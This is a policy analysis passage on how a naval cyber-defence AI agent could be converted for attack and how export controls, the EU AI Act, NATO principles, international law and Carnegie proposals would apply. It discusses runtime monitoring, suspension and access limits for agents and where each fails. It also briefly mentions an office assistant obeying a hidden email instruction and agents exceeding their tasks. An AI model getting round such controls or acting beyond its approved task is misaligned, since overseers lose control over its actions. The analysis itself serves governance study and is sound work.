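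A company that needs a licence may still get one. For military goods, national authorities consider matters such as the buyer's record on human rights and humanitarian law and the risk that the goods will end up elsewhere. A close ally might get a licence for either version. The company would, however, have to tell its government about the conversion, which no EDF rule requires.

The control also covers some conversions done abroad. The technology on the military list includes "technical assistance", such as instruction, training and consulting. The company's engineers could therefore need a licence to help the foreign navy add attack tools, even if they sent no software. This is one of the few rules that apply to the transfer of skills, though authorities can detect such help less easily than a shipment.

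A trained policy is harder to classify. It is largely a file of numbers, but the military list defines software as programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out. The numbers might instead count as technical data, which can include models and algorithms. If an exporter sent only a newly trained attack policy to a navy that already had the rest of the agent, the authorities would have to decide whether the policy was software or technical data.

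The hardest export to judge would be an agent whose list of permitted machines is an ordinary setting. The company could design and sell the agent for defence in good faith, and the buyer could remove the limit in minutes. The agent could then do damage on any machine the buyer already had access to. Neither export-control list specifies how difficult a defensive limit must be to remove.

General-purpose AI models create a larger gap because their developers have not specially designed them for intrusion, but governments can restrict them by other means. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer, including defenders. According to Lawfare, access returned on 1 July 2026.

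### Rules for military AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The frigate's agent is therefore outside the Act both before and after its conversion. If a civilian port authority used the same agent, the exclusion would no longer apply. The Act distinguishes military from civilian use, not defence from attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that some of the most consequential autonomous cyber capabilities may emerge where the Act covers least.

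NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in its 2021 AI strategy, apply to military AI. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability and governability matter most when converting a defensive agent for attack.

Under the reliability principle, an AI application should have well-defined uses, and its owners should test it for those uses throughout its life. A navy that converted the frigate's agent would have to define the new use and test the agent again, because good results against malware on its own ship would be weak evidence of how well it would attack another fleet. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That is difficult with any agent that has lost its link, whether it is defending or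 attacking.

These principles could make converting a defensive agent for attack more careful and better documented, but they would not prevent it, because an attack agent can also be lawful, well tested and easy to switch off. Allies also apply the principles to their own national systems, so a government that wanted to keep an offensive programme secret would be responsible for checking its own compliance.

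The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on military capabilities, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025. It gives developers and users of military AI non-binding advice. Being trustworthy does not make an agent defensive. An attacking agent that disables only the intended radar is more trustworthy than one that also disables a nearby hospital. Documentation of an agent's purpose and tests would still help an auditor compare what the developer approved with what a navy is using.

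### When a defence agent acts on someone else's computer

Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga studied autonomous cyber capabilities under international law for the CCDCOE in 2019. International law matters even if nobody converts the frigate's agent for attack. The original agent might trace malware to a computer in another country and, if its limits allowed, disable that computer to protect the ship. This would not automatically be illegal, but the navy would need a legal justification that it does not need for actions on its own network.

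**Sovereignty.** A state can normally act on its own military computers, and on an ally's with the ally's consent. Without consent, the legality of an action depends on its effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber law hosted by the CCDCOE, says that a remote operation could violate sovereignty by damaging equipment or stopping it from working, but it records disagreement among its experts about smaller effects. Britain does not accept that sovereignty provides a separate rule against cyber operations, whereas France takes a much stricter view, so an action by the agent that Britain considers lawful could be unlawful in France's view.

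**Use of force.** Governments and lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. If an agent disabled one server to stop malware, the effects would rarely be comparable. They could be much more serious if the server also controlled a power station, even though the agent's task was only defensive. A state can use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but most intrusions are not serious enough to count as one.

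A state can sometimes answer another state's unlawful act with a countermeasure, a proportionate act that would otherwise be unlawful. To rely on this, the navy would need to know that a state was responsible for the malware. An agent that acted within seconds might have identified only the computer that sent the orders. If that computer belonged to an uninvolved company in a third country, the navy could not justify harm to that country as a countermeasure against the attacker. It might plead necessity, but only if an essential interest faced grave and imminent danger.

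A navy would still be responsible for an attack if its software chose the target. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, but expect autonomy to make responsibility harder to prove. An agent might go beyond its original task, and the victim would see only the effects. The navy could check its logs to see whether the agent had malfunctioned or followed its instructions, but it would have little reason to share them with an opponent.

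In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets, subject to limits that protect civilians. The EU maintains at the United Nations that these limits also apply to cyber operations. The navy could lawfully use the converted agent to shut down an enemy warship's radar if it took proper precautions and expected no excessive harm to civilians. International law therefore restricts how a state uses the converted agent but does not prohibit the conversion.

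### The Carnegie proposals

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe's problem is "regulatory fit" rather than the volume of regulation. EU rules mostly assess products before they go on sale and concentrate on the companies that develop them. An agent's behaviour depends on the tools, data and permissions it receives afterwards, so an agent that passes a test in one setting may be unsafe in another. Their paper, which the EU helped to fund, proposes more control over agents while they are running.

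Most of its examples are civilian, such as an office assistant that follows a hidden instruction in an email. Some of its proposals would also help detect or prevent the conversion of a military agent, if governments applied them to their armed forces.

| Proposal | What it could do about a conversion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record agents' actions and monitor them in operation | Show that an agent has acted outside its own network | The owner controls the records |
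| Set clear limits on access and actions | Keep a defence agent to approved machines and tools | The owner may be able to change them |
| Suspend agents whose behaviour changes | Stop an unauthorised conversion | Fails if the agent cannot receive the order |
| Control access to AI models, computing and hosting | Cut off an attacker that depends on a supplier | Does not affect an agent running on local hardware |
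| Require political approval and a risk assessment for high-risk uses | Make a minister answerable for the decision | The minister may approve, and the public may not find out |
| Agree international red lines | Forbid autonomous attacks on hospitals, civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems | Leaves attacks on most military targets lawful |

Political approval is the most useful of these measures against deliberate conversion to offensive use, because it applies to the owner's decision as well as to the software. Monitoring and suspension would be better at catching a malfunctioning agent or an operator who had changed an agent without permission.

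The proposals would need separate military versions. Under the proposals, ENISA would lead coordination with national response teams, but a navy is unlikely to report a secret cyber-defence agent's actions to a civilian agency. Regular reports could also reveal an agent that has to stay hidden, such as an AICA. The agent could store protected records and deliver them later, but then nobody could intervene in time.

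The strongest objection to tighter limits is that they would slow defenders more than attackers, who can ignore the rules. Csernatoni and Pawlak make much of this argument themselves when they call for Europe to invest in AI that detects and contains intrusions faster, because attackers are already using AI to save time. In NATO's illustrative timeline, Blue-17 contained the malware after 12 seconds. If an officer had needed two minutes to approve that step, the malware would have had more than ten times as long to work.

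The objection is much weaker if the agent needs approval only to act outside its owner's network. The frigate's agent could isolate an infected machine at once and request approval before acting on a computer in another country. Waiting would usually do the ship little harm, because isolation would already have cut the malware's connection to that computer. The harm could be greater if one remote computer were directing attacks on a hundred ships, some of them without a working agent. Commanders could prepare for this by approving a narrow response in advance.

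Another objection is that Europe would restrain itself while its opponents did not. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that pushing for international limits on autonomous cyber weapons would work only if backed by credible deterrence. They favour spending on defence and recovery over trying to match American or Chinese offensive power. That would mean more defence agents in European armed forces, and so more software that somebody could convert for attack.

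They also suggest procurement criteria, which ministries could apply to military agents without waiting for a new law. A navy could buy an agent that checks its list of permitted machines against the supplier's digital signature, so that the navy could not extend the list to other machines without the supplier's knowledge. Navies would probably resist giving a company that much control, especially in wartime. The US government's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the problem. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, and when Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.
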